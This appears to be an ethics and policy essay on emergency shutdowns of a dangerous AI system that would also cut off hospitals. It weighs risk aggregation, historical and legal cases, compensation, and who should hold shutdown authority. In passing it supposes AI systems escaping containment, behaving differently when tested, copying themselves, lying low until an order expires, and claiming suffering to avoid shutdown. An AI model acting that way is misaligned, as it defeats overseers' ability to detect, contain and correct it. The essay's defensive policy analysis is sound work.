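Voorhoeve's view suits containment because it lets responders count the kidney damage and lost limbs on both sides while ignoring the lost television. It has trouble with risk, however. Norcross (1998) observes in *Great harms from small benefits grow* that most of us think one death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five on average. We also let people run risks of that size to avoid headaches, for example by driving to a pharmacy. If both judgments are right, one death is better than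 a large enough number of headaches.

Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* raises a related problem about repeated risks. Suppose responders reconnect a shopping site an hour before a clinic, at a one-in-a-million risk to one patient. That seems fairly harmless, but if responders everywhere did it a million times, a patient would probably die so that shopping sites could be reconnected first. Lazar asks whether each of those risks could still be permissible. I think officials writing a rule for reconnecting services have to consider the whole series, because they know that others will follow the rule repeatedly.

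### One patient's death and a small risk to millions

In *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025), a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that would halve a country's risk of a fatal catastrophe, from one in a million to one in two million. The country has 100 million people, so the research would save 50 lives on average. But it would lower each citizen's risk of being killed by only one in two million, a far smaller benefit than the rest of a life that each patient would gain from treatment. Curran argues that anyone who doubts that we may add up such tiny claims should also doubt that Arthur is even permitted to fund the research.

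*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its main case, 100 Texans will certainly die unless we save them, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed. Removing the risk to New York saves 800 people on average. The standard views that allow some adding up of harms across people still favour saving the Texans, because a one-in-10,000 risk of death looks trivial next to certain death.

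Francis thinks the same reasoning goes badly wrong if a lottery is sure to kill 800 of the eight million. Each New Yorker's risk is still one in 10,000, so if we looked only at individual risks, we would save one Californian, Ted, and let the 800 die. Francis's solution is to first count the New Yorkers' claims because they face death, and then reduce each claim according to how unlikely that death is.

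The choice between these views makes a large difference in the invented case. Suppose the five extra deaths from closing the medical lanes all fall among 100 intensive-care patients, so that each patient's risk of dying rises by five percentage points. Closing the lanes also removes another 15% of the danger to each of the 10,000 people the AI system threatens. If that danger is 1% likely, each of them becomes 0.15 percentage points safer.

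Someone who compared these people one at a time would keep the lanes open unless the danger was more than 33% likely. On Francis's view the threshold is 0.33%, the same as in the expected-harm comparison. The 33% threshold wouldn't change if the system threatened eight billion people instead of 10,000, because each person's risk would be the same. Comparing people one at a time is therefore very close to flipping Taurek's coin, which is a good reason to prefer Francis's view when the numbers are this unequal.

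The patients can still object that their risk is concentrated. After most alarms, five patients will have died even though nobody outside the hospital would have died if the system had been left running. On Francis's view, this loss is the same as five deaths scattered across a country. I would give the concentration some extra weight, but far less than a hundredfold.

### A policy that everyone might accept in advance

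Governments usually decide how to handle shutdowns before anyone knows who will be in hospital at the time. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends ex ante contractualism, which judges such policies by the prospects they give each person beforehand. In the standard example, described by Francis, a vaccine would protect 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing each child. About 100 children will die, but if the disease is bad enough, vaccination is a good bet for every child, so nobody has a reasonable objection.

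Under ex post contractualism, we judge an act from the standpoint of the people who will end up worst off. Suppose a vaccine protects children from a disease but will almost certainly kill at least one of them. That child's complaint is much stronger than that of a child who catches the disease and recovers, so the view seems to forbid the vaccine, which is hard to accept.

Endörfer thinks contractualism is less restrictive than it looks. Most of us accept that ambulances may break traffic rules, although they sometimes run people over. Ex ante contractualists can justify this by saying that each of us may need an ambulance one day. Ex post contractualists can say that speeding ambulances prevent more deaths than they cause, which also explains why they may not speed to deliver medicine for a cold. Both could accept a shutdown policy on similar grounds.

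They disagree about people who bear the risk without sharing properly in the benefit. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, and a shutdown policy removes 95% of that risk. The policy leads to one shutdown a year, which kills 600 people in a country of 60 million.

| Person | Yearly risk of death the policy removes | Yearly risk of death it adds |
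|---|---|---|
| Average resident | 95 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Someone who uses a ventilator at home, with a 1% chance of dying in each shutdown | 95 in a million | 10,000 in a million |

The average resident should welcome this policy, but the ventilator user should not, even in advance, because it adds about a hundred times as much risk for her as it removes. Officials who tell her that it makes everyone safer are wrong. They could try to make it true by giving her a long-lasting battery and a nurse who will come when the power fails. If they can't reduce her risk enough, they have to admit that they are asking her to bear a loss for other people.

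Most intensive-care patients are in a different position. A patient admitted three days ago after a car crash gained from the policy when the government adopted it, because she was as likely as anyone else to need protection from the AI system. But on the day of the alarm she is one of the people facing a 5% risk, and the responders know which ward she is in.

Frick thinks that when a policy works through several separate acts, each act must be justifiable to the people it affects at that stage, even if they would have agreed to the policy beforehand. Otherwise, a lottery that picked people for deadly medical experiments might be justified, since before the draw everyone could expect to gain from the cures. So responders must justify cutting the patient off today, and can't rely only on the claim that she would have agreed to the policy last year.

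Frick also accepts that morality isn't only about individual prospects. To explain why we should save the 800 New Yorkers and not Ted, he adds a separate set of reasons to make people better off. Francis replies that if those reasons give the right answers by themselves, the reasons based on individual prospects are unnecessary. For the patients, though, reasons based on individual prospects are useful even if they don't settle what to do, because they show who has the strongest complaint and therefore whom the responders should help first.

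### Moving the bombs away from central London

In 1944, the British government had to decide whether to shift a deadly risk from some Londoners to others. Burri (2015), who went through the government's files for *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, found that German flying bombs were already falling short of their likely target, Charing Cross. Their average point of impact was in Dulwich, about four miles to the south-east. Philosophers usually describe the case as a choice between leaving the bombs to hit central London and diverting them to the unaffected south, but the south was already being hit.

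The Germans relied on spies in London to report where the bombs fell, but many were working for Britain. Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired the Home Defence Executive, proposed that these double agents select their reports to make the bombs seem to be flying too far. The Germans would then shorten the range and hit less crowded districts further south-east. Officials estimated that moving the average point of impact six miles south-east would save 1,600 lives a month, while letting it drift to Charing Cross would kill another 500 people.

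On July 28, with Churchill absent, the War Cabinet refused. Ministers said it was not the government's place to authorise something that would increase casualties in parts of South London, and that their position would be "indefensible" if this became public. They asked for reports that would merely confuse the enemy. Stewart answered that this would not work because the Germans would average whatever reports they received. On August 15 the War Cabinet told him to keep the bombs from landing further north-west and allowed him, within limits, to encourage the Germans to think they did not need to lengthen the bombs' range.

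It isn't clear how much the deception staff did to redirect the flying bombs. The average point of impact over the whole campaign was in Beckenham, eight miles from Charing Cross, which suggests that the staff did shift the bombs outwards.

Burri thinks the ministers had reason to hesitate. The government also shot down flying bombs over the countryside, which put some rural people at slightly greater risk. But those people remained much safer than Londoners, so they were sharing a burden, whereas under Stewart's plan one group would bear most of it. Burri still thinks the plan was justifiable, given how many lives it could save, provided that the government tried as hard to end the bombing afterwards as it would have if the bombs were hitting everyone.

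South Londoners doubted that the government was trying to stop the attacks. Some wrote to newspapers that the attacks would soon stop if Whitehall, where the ministers worked, were being hit. Churchill apparently had the same suspicion. In February 1945 he complained that the Air Ministry wasn't exerting itself as it would be "forced to do" if Whitehall were the target. The Air Ministry replied in detail that it was already doing all it reasonably could.

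Both parts of Burri's argument apply to containment. Responders can share the burden by moving patients out of the cut-off region, so that many hospitals become slightly more crowded and none has to manage without its computers for a month. Responders also have to keep working at full speed after the AI system is contained, when most people are out of danger and the only people still dying may be patients in one region whom nobody in the capital knows.

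The patients have a stronger complaint than the residents of Beckenham in one respect. The bombs were real and were going to land somewhere, whereas a shutdown creates a new danger and may turn out to have been unnecessary.

### Three answers from the courts

In February 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane that someone meant to use to kill people. The court held that the constitution didn't allow the armed forces to use military weapons for this purpose. It also held that shooting down a plane with innocent people on board would violate their right to life and their human dignity.

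The court reasoned that the passengers and crew are helpless, and that a state that kills them to save others treats them as mere objects of its rescue operation. It rejected the argument that they would die soon anyway, since the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it will last. It also rejected the idea that people accept this fate when they board a plane. It doubted that officials would be able to learn enough about what was happening on board in the few minutes available. The state must also protect people on the ground, but only by means the constitution permits.

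The ruling doesn't straightforwardly forbid cutting power to a hospital. Shooting down a plane kills everyone on board, while a power cut puts patients at risk but most of them survive. The court also left open what citizens might owe when an attack is meant to destroy the state and its legal order, because it said the law wasn't about such attacks. An AI system that threatened to take permanent control of a country might be such an attack.

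*Surocco v. Geary* (1853) gives officials far more freedom. On Christmas Eve 1849, fire was spreading through San Francisco, and the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had Pascal Surocco's house blown up to stop it. Surocco, who was still carrying out his goods, sued for what he could have saved. California's Supreme Court ruled that someone who destroys a building in good faith, under apparent necessity, to stop a fire is not personally liable. The house would have burned anyway, and waiting for owners to empty their houses would often make demolition useless. But the court said that necessity must be clearly shown, and hoped the legislature would arrange compensation.

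In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a private company saved its own property by damaging someone else's. A storm hit Duluth in November 1905 while the steamship *Reynolds* was at Vincent's dock. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock. Minnesota's Supreme Court agreed that this was sensible seamanship, but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock. Two judges dissented, arguing that anyone who runs a dock takes on the risk of storms.

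### Warning, compensation and reconnection

*Surocco* supports acting without a warning when the delay would defeat the purpose. But the court was considering the loss of furniture, and patients have a much stronger claim to a few minutes' notice. Unlike the house, which would have burned anyway, the patients would not have died without the responders' action. The German court's concern about people who can do nothing to affect their fate also supports giving a warning. Responders should therefore give one unless they have good reason to think the AI system would exploit the delay.

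The cases on paying for damage are more consistent than they first appear. An official who orders a justified shutdown shouldn't have to pay for the damage personally, or officials would be too afraid to act. But that doesn't mean the victims should bear the loss. In *Vincent*, the captain did nothing wrong, and the company still had to pay. Likewise, a family that loses a parent when responders cut off a hospital can accept that the decision was right and still ask who will support the children.

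Endörfer shows why a small payment to everyone beforehand wouldn't be enough. In his example, aeroplane debris has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting each person under a flight path, and it takes off the arm of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. The airline could pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance, or pay each injured person $500,000. Beforehand, both options have the same expected value for each person, so ex ante contractualism gives no reason to prefer the second. But it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents. It would be similarly callous for a cloud company to tell a dead patient's family that the hospital had already received a small discount for accepting the risk of a shutdown.

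No payment can make up for a death, as Endörfer accepts. Money can support the patient's family or pay for a survivor's care, but promising it can't justify an otherwise unjustified shutdown. It would be particularly bad if officials began to think that paying compensation allowed them to sacrifice the patients in a ward.

I think the developer who created the danger should usually be the one who ultimately pays. The company in *Vincent* had to pay even though it hadn't caused the storm, and the case against a developer is stronger because it helped cause the danger. The developer also expected to profit from the system, while the patients may never have used it. But families shouldn't have to wait for a lawsuit to establish which model did what, or go uncompensated if the developer goes bankrupt. A public fund could pay them within weeks and recover the money from the developer later. If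 the alarm was false because officials ignored good evidence, the state should pay.

Making the developer pay compensation for every patient who dies in a shutdown, however, gives it a reason to keep quiet about a model it suspects is dangerous. It would face no claims if the model then killed everybody, because nobody would be left to sue. Developers should therefore pay part of the charge in advance, through compulsory insurance or a levy on running powerful systems, and a developer who reports a danger promptly should owe less than one who hides it.

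Responders should first reconnect the services whose loss gives people the strongest complaints. A ward whose patients are deteriorating comes before a bank whose customers are annoyed, however many customers it has, unless the bank's failure is stopping people from buying food or medicine. Under the German ruling, responders also shouldn't put a patient lower on the list because she probably has only six months to live. In *Vincent*, the crew kept renewing the ropes, and each time they chose to go on using the dock. Responders who keep a hospital offline for a third week are likewise choosing again to make its patients bear the harm, and they owe the hospital more help than they did on the first day.

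### The contained system's own interests

Containment might also harm the AI system itself. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that a system merits moral consideration if, given the evidence, there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation built from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her developers test her in secret and use standard safety techniques, such as confining her, monitoring her and changing her goals. If Emma has a mind like ours, this treatment could seriously wrong her. They think similar worries apply to advanced successors of today's language models.

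They conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until someone has worked out how to treat them properly, not that people should leave the systems unaligned. That doesn't help operators whose system already exists and may be escaping.

A dangerous system could also be innocent. It didn't choose its training, and its goals may result from somebody else's mistake. In a case Burri discusses, a gust of wind blows a man called Bob down a well towards you, and he will kill you by landing on you unless you vaporise him first. Thomson thinks you may, because Bob would violate your right not to be killed even though he isn't at fault. McMahan thinks you may not, because Bob has done nothing to lose his own right to life. Burri would toss a coin. Even if McMahan is right when a single life is at stake, the reason to stop Bob would be much stronger if he threatened 10,000 people. Operators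 can also usually stop an AI system without destroying it.

The main doubt is whether current systems have any interests at all. Nobody has a reliable test for this, and a system's statements about itself are weak evidence, because it learned to talk from people who do have feelings. A system trying to avoid a shutdown would also have a reason to say it was suffering.

It is also unclear how much a shutdown would harm the system. If the operators keep the weights, they can run it again later, so a shutdown may be closer to long anaesthesia than to death. Deleting the weights would be more serious. How to count copies is also unclear. If every copy had the same claim as a patient, a system could outweigh all the patients in a hospital by copying itself a thousand times. One answer is to ignore copies that the system made without permission, as a threshold deontologist can ignore people whom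 officials put in danger to reach the threshold. This rule seems reasonable for emergencies, though it would be harsh on the copies if they turned out to be conscious.

A small chance that the system has interests shouldn't stop operators from cutting it off when people's lives are at risk. But it does give them a reason to store the weights offline instead of deleting them, as long as they can keep anyone from stealing or restarting the stored copy.

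## Who may decide, and how the argument can be misused

In an emergency, the people who decide whether to cut off a cloud region also supply the estimates that justify the decision. In the invented case, cutting off everything is better than exempting the medical lanes if the danger is more than about 0.33% likely. Nobody outside the control room can tell whether an odd burst of network traffic makes the danger 0.1% or 1% likely. An official who wanted the region offline for another reason, perhaps because an opposition newspaper runs its website there, would only have to write down the higher figure, and the rest of the argument would be correct.

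A developer can cheat in the other direction by writing down the lower figure, or by pointing to the hospitals that use its model whenever anyone proposes switching it off. Even an honest person with a lot to lose from one answer may mistakenly come to believe the other, especially with only an hour to think.

A shutdown can be justified even if a particular person shouldn't have the power to order it. A legislature that creates the power gives it to everyone who will ever hold the office, so it has to consider what careless or vindictive officials would do with it.

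### Four possible deciders

The developer, the company that runs the data centre, a government or an automatic trigger could each make the decision.

| Decider | Information | Speed | Interests | What a dead patient's family can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Good on the model, poor on who shares its servers | Seconds or minutes | Loses money and reputation by stopping | Sue, probably without having a contract |
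| Infrastructure operator | Good on who shares the servers, poor on the model | Minutes | Both the developer and the hospital pay it | Press the hospital to use its contract |
| Government | Can combine companies' reports with intelligence | Usually hours or days | Fears blame, may seek political advantage | Vote, go to court, demand an inquiry |
| Automatic trigger | Only the signals its designers chose | Under a second | None, but its designers have some | Complain to whoever set the threshold |

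Unlike outsiders, the developer can usually compare a model's logs with its behaviour in tests. But those tests aren't fully reliable. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) note in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that models may behave differently when tested. OpenAI also took four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents.

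Many campaigners don't trust developers to set the rules. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter urging the US Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. The groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. This is a good argument against letting a developer decide when its model may keep running, but a much weaker one against letting it switch its own model off, because a company seldom profits from doing that.

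The infrastructure operator knows that a hospital's dosage software runs two racks away, which the developer may not know. It can also act without understanding the model, as Hugging Face did when it stopped the intrusion before anyone knew the source. But the hospital and the developer are both its customers, and the developer may pay it a thousand times as much. Some cloud companies also sell their own AI models, so they could gain from shutting down a competitor's.

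Of the four, only a government has any claim to decide between the patients and everyone else, because it answers to both. Its accountability to the patients is still fairly weak, because six bereaved families have hardly any votes and officials can keep their evidence secret on security grounds. Officials also depend on companies for most of what they know about a model, and may give orders that a company can't carry out precisely, as they did in June 2026 when they barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

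It makes sense to divide authority by who will be harmed. A developer should be free to stop its own model at any time, provided it has a fallback for customers whose safety depends on it. An operator should be free to isolate a suspect customer's machines for a short time. If the systems to be shut off or isolated include other people's essential services, a public official should decide, using information that the law requires the developer and operator to provide. Gruetzemacher's escalating levels of approval follow a similar principle.

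### A simulated crisis meeting

RAND's exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents gives some idea of how such officials might behave. Each of its four runs simulated a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. Participants had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss possible responses, and recommend one to the president.

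The participants first needed to know who or what was attacking. Smith and colleagues report that they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. Many also thought that current capabilities were inadequate, and that if a rogue AI was responsible, its spread through so many systems might make an effective response nearly impossible. They wanted more resilient infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

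Four runs of a role-playing exercise can't show what a real cabinet would do, but the finding about attribution makes sense. If the attackers are people in another country, cutting off a cloud region at home may kill patients and leave the attackers' machines running. Mistaking a rogue AI system for a Chinese attack could be worse, because the president might retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

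Responders don't always need to identify the attacker before they act. A company can block a malicious connection without knowing who is behind it. Identifying the attacker matters more when a measure does more harm, so officials should be able to approve small defensive steps while the investigation continues.

Somani and colleagues found a similar lack of preparation in July 2025. Governments and companies had no common framework for analysing loss of control, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that governments and developers agree on how to define and detect loss of control. They also wanted developers to write and regularly rehearse procedures for raising the alarm, and to prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

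The report recommended that governments consider requiring incident reports, tracking computing resources, and protecting employees who report dangers. Employee protection matters because the first person to see the evidence may work for the company with the most to lose from a shutdown. The report also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

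Any rehearsal should include hospital staff, because people who work for governments and AI companies won't know how long a ward can manage without its dosage software.

### When a machine should decide

An automatic trigger is useful when people would be too slow and a mistake would do little harm. A trigger that goes off by mistake once a month wastes twelve hours of computing a year if it halts one research job for an hour each time. If it instead cuts off the hypothetical cloud region until someone has inspected every machine, it kills about 72 patients a year.

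Whether a harm can be undone matters as well as how large it is. A trigger could block the suspect model's connections for ten minutes, leave the hospitals' connections alone, and alert an engineer. This would give the engineer ten minutes to think if the alarm was real, and lose only ten minutes of the model's work if it was false.

The designers also have to decide what happens if nobody responds. If the measure affects only the suspect model, the safer default is to keep the model off. If the measure cuts off hospitals, reconnecting them is usually better unless someone with authority extends the order, since patients could otherwise die because the engineer on duty was asleep.

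If the triggers in every cloud region used the same detection software, one faulty update like CrowdStrike's could cut off all the regions on the same morning, leaving no nearby hospital able to take another's patients.

People can also ask whether an alarm makes sense. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. An automated trigger would have retaliated unless its designers had foreseen that error.

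Relying on a person also has risks. Another officer might have believed the alarm, and a person watching an AI system might ignore a real one. An automatic trigger at least acts even when an executive doesn't want to lose a day's revenue. This is another reason to use one for stopping the developer's own model, where acting too readily does little harm to anyone else.

### Distrusting an argument for harming people

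Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people should distrust their own reasoning when it tells them to harm others for a greater good. In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that evolution favoured people who sincerely believed they should take power for the good of the tribe and then used it to benefit themselves. If so, a sincere belief that you must break the rules for everyone's sake may still be unreliable.

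Yudkowsky compares the human brain to a computer with corrupted hardware. He concludes that, for the good of the tribe, people shouldn't cheat to seize power even when doing so seems likely to benefit it. He justifies this constraint by its consequences. He argues that people are bad at recognising when harming one person to save many would work, but he doesn't say that such harm is wrong in itself.

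He applies this to the choice between killing one person and letting five die. In the puzzle, you know that the killing will save the five and that nothing else can. Yudkowsky replies that no human can be that sure. He accepts that a mind without our tendency to be corrupted by power could rightly kill the one, but he does not give himself that permission.

The argument doesn't depend on the evolutionary story, which is speculative, since people reason in their own favour whatever the cause. Suppose officials consider 1,000 possible shutdowns, of which 10 are justified. They recognise all 10, but also talk themselves into 5% of the other 990, or about 50. They are then wrong about 50 of the roughly 60 shutdowns they believe are justified. If they feel equally certain about all of them, their certainty doesn't help them tell which ones are.

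This argument applies most strongly to people who act alone or in secret. An engineer who becomes convinced that her employer's model will kill everyone might plan to destroy the substation that powers it, which also supplies a hospital. She can't consult anyone who might disagree without revealing the plan, so she is unlikely to discover a mistake. The argument also applies to a minister who asks for permanent control over every network because of one frightening incident. It applies less strongly to a technician who follows a published procedure to stop her own company's model.

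Yudkowsky supports drastic action by governments. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, he called for an international ban on large AI training runs and said countries should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. Such an airstrike would probably kill innocent people. His position is compatible with his warning to individuals if states announce the rule publicly and apply it to everyone, but the states would still be relying on the kind of argument he warns individuals about.

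The obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that refusing to act also kills people. If the danger in the invented case is 50% likely, leaving the region running leads to 5,000 expected deaths, compared with 256 under the full cut-off. People who decide to do nothing are also relying on the same unreliable brains. For example, a developer's executives may find it very easy to believe that the alarm is false when the alternative is switching off their main product.

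Yudkowsky concedes that refusing to consider such cases seems like a dodge. He points out that every legal system has some answer, written or not, to how many innocent people it will imprison to catch the guilty.

Rules agreed in advance deal with part of the problem. The people who write them don't yet know which company will be under suspicion or which hospital will lose its computers, so they have less opportunity to favour anyone. They can take months to write the rules and can invite objections from people who will bear the harm. During the emergency, the operators only have to decide whether the evidence meets the rule.

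People can still deceive themselves when they answer that smaller question, particularly if the rule uses words like "serious" or "imminent". The people who write the rules can also be biased. A cabinet might write rules that exempt government offices but not clinics.

Creating the power to halt AI development carries a larger risk. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) want an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development when people decide to. They think this is the most credible way to avoid human extinction. But even they rate the risk of "bad lock-in", in which harmful values or a harmful regime become permanent, as medium under their plan. They also list a suitable emergency response plan for governments and AI projects as an open question.

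### What the US bills would allow

The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in July 2026, would give the decision to the Homeland Security Secretary, who would consult the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A company that disobeyed a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

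The size of that penalty could affect bystanders, because it would give a developer a strong reason to obey in the quickest and broadest way available, even if that also cut off a hospital. The penalties Roll Call describes are all for doing too little.

By early December, Congress had three more proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

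| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who would supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models it finds dangerous | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model it hasn't approved | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | The release of models that seem unacceptably dangerous, and other models by emergency order | Government evaluators working inside AI companies |

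Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would need permission before releasing a model, so any doubt would count against release. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, but it could apply before a model is released. The newsletter Policy Gradients notes that the version introduced in July provided for suspending a model's development as well as its deployment.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would let the government block releases, limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, and require a specified level of human oversight. One of its sponsors says its emergency power would apply when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger" (quoted in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

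That phrase leaves a lot to the Commerce Secretary's discretion. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, on the commentary site Bureau of AI, points out that it is a standard of judgment and not a measurement. The Secretary could decide that it covers a 1% chance of killing a million people, or that it doesn't because a 1% chance doesn't sound like an immediate danger.

The timing makes this worse. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The government could therefore order halts before it had most of the new arrangements for judging whether they were needed. The sponsors could reasonably answer that a dangerous model might need to be halted within those 18 months. In that case, the bill should at least define from the first day what evidence an emergency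 order requires.

Anthropic has drafted a bill with a more definite test. The government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thinks the company's business interests outweighed its safety concerns.

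Whether 50 deaths is a sensible threshold depends on what the government is stopping. Blocking an unreleased model does very little harm to bystanders, so it seems wrong to let a model go on sale just because it threatens only 40 people. Cutting off forty hospitals does more harm, so if the danger in the invented case threatened 50 people instead of 10,000, the operators should exempt the medical lanes unless the danger was more than about 67% likely.

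The three proposals protect patients indirectly by concentrating on models before release, when no hospital relies on them yet. An emergency halt could come much later. The sponsors' summary of SAFE AI and Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills mention no duty to keep essential services running during a halt. Jacobs mentions critical infrastructure, but as something unchecked AI threatens. Summaries often omit details, so the proposals may include such a duty, and Congress can still add one before it passes anything.

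SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That rule might not cover a patient who died because the government halted a model, since the halt, not an action by the model, would have caused the death. A short clause on compensation could settle the question.

Since none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, more than one government might be able to order a shutdown. In November, California published recommendations that include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A hospital could then find that the federal government had lifted its order while California's was still in force. The two governments should agree beforehand on who tells the hospital it can reconnect.

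### Safeguards for an emergency order

Dishonest officials can use any rule that honest ones can, but a law can make the power harder to misuse and mistakes easier to notice. It should include at least these safeguards.

1. A standard of evidence that rises with the expected harm to bystanders. Before acting, officials should write down how likely they think the danger is, what they base that on, and why a narrower measure won't do.
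2. A named official with authority to give the order, and a deputy in case that person is unreachable. Neither should have a financial interest in the developer, its competitors or the cloud company.
3. A time limit of perhaps 24 hours for any order that cuts off essential services. Extending it should require fresh evidence and approval from someone more senior.
4. An independent review that starts within days, with power to lift the order. The reviewers should hear from the hospitals as well as the developer, and should also examine serious alarms on which officials decided not to act.
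5. Published reasons. On the first day, officials should announce who gave the order, what it covers and when it expires, and they should publish the evidence as soon as that is safe.

The current US system does badly on the last of these. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises President Trump's June executive order on AI for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration still hadn't published its framework for AI models, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Hospitals can't prepare without knowing the rules.

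Some secrecy is reasonable during an emergency, because an escaped AI system might read public announcements. Officials can withhold how they detected the system and which machines they plan to search next, and still tell a hospital how long it should expect to be offline.

The time limit is also risky because a hostile system that knew about it might stay inactive until the order expired. Officials could extend the order, but they would have little new evidence to justify doing so if the system was inactive. They should be allowed to justify an extension by citing what remains to be searched, such as a group of uninspected servers, as long as they say when the inspection will finish and what the hospitals will do until then.
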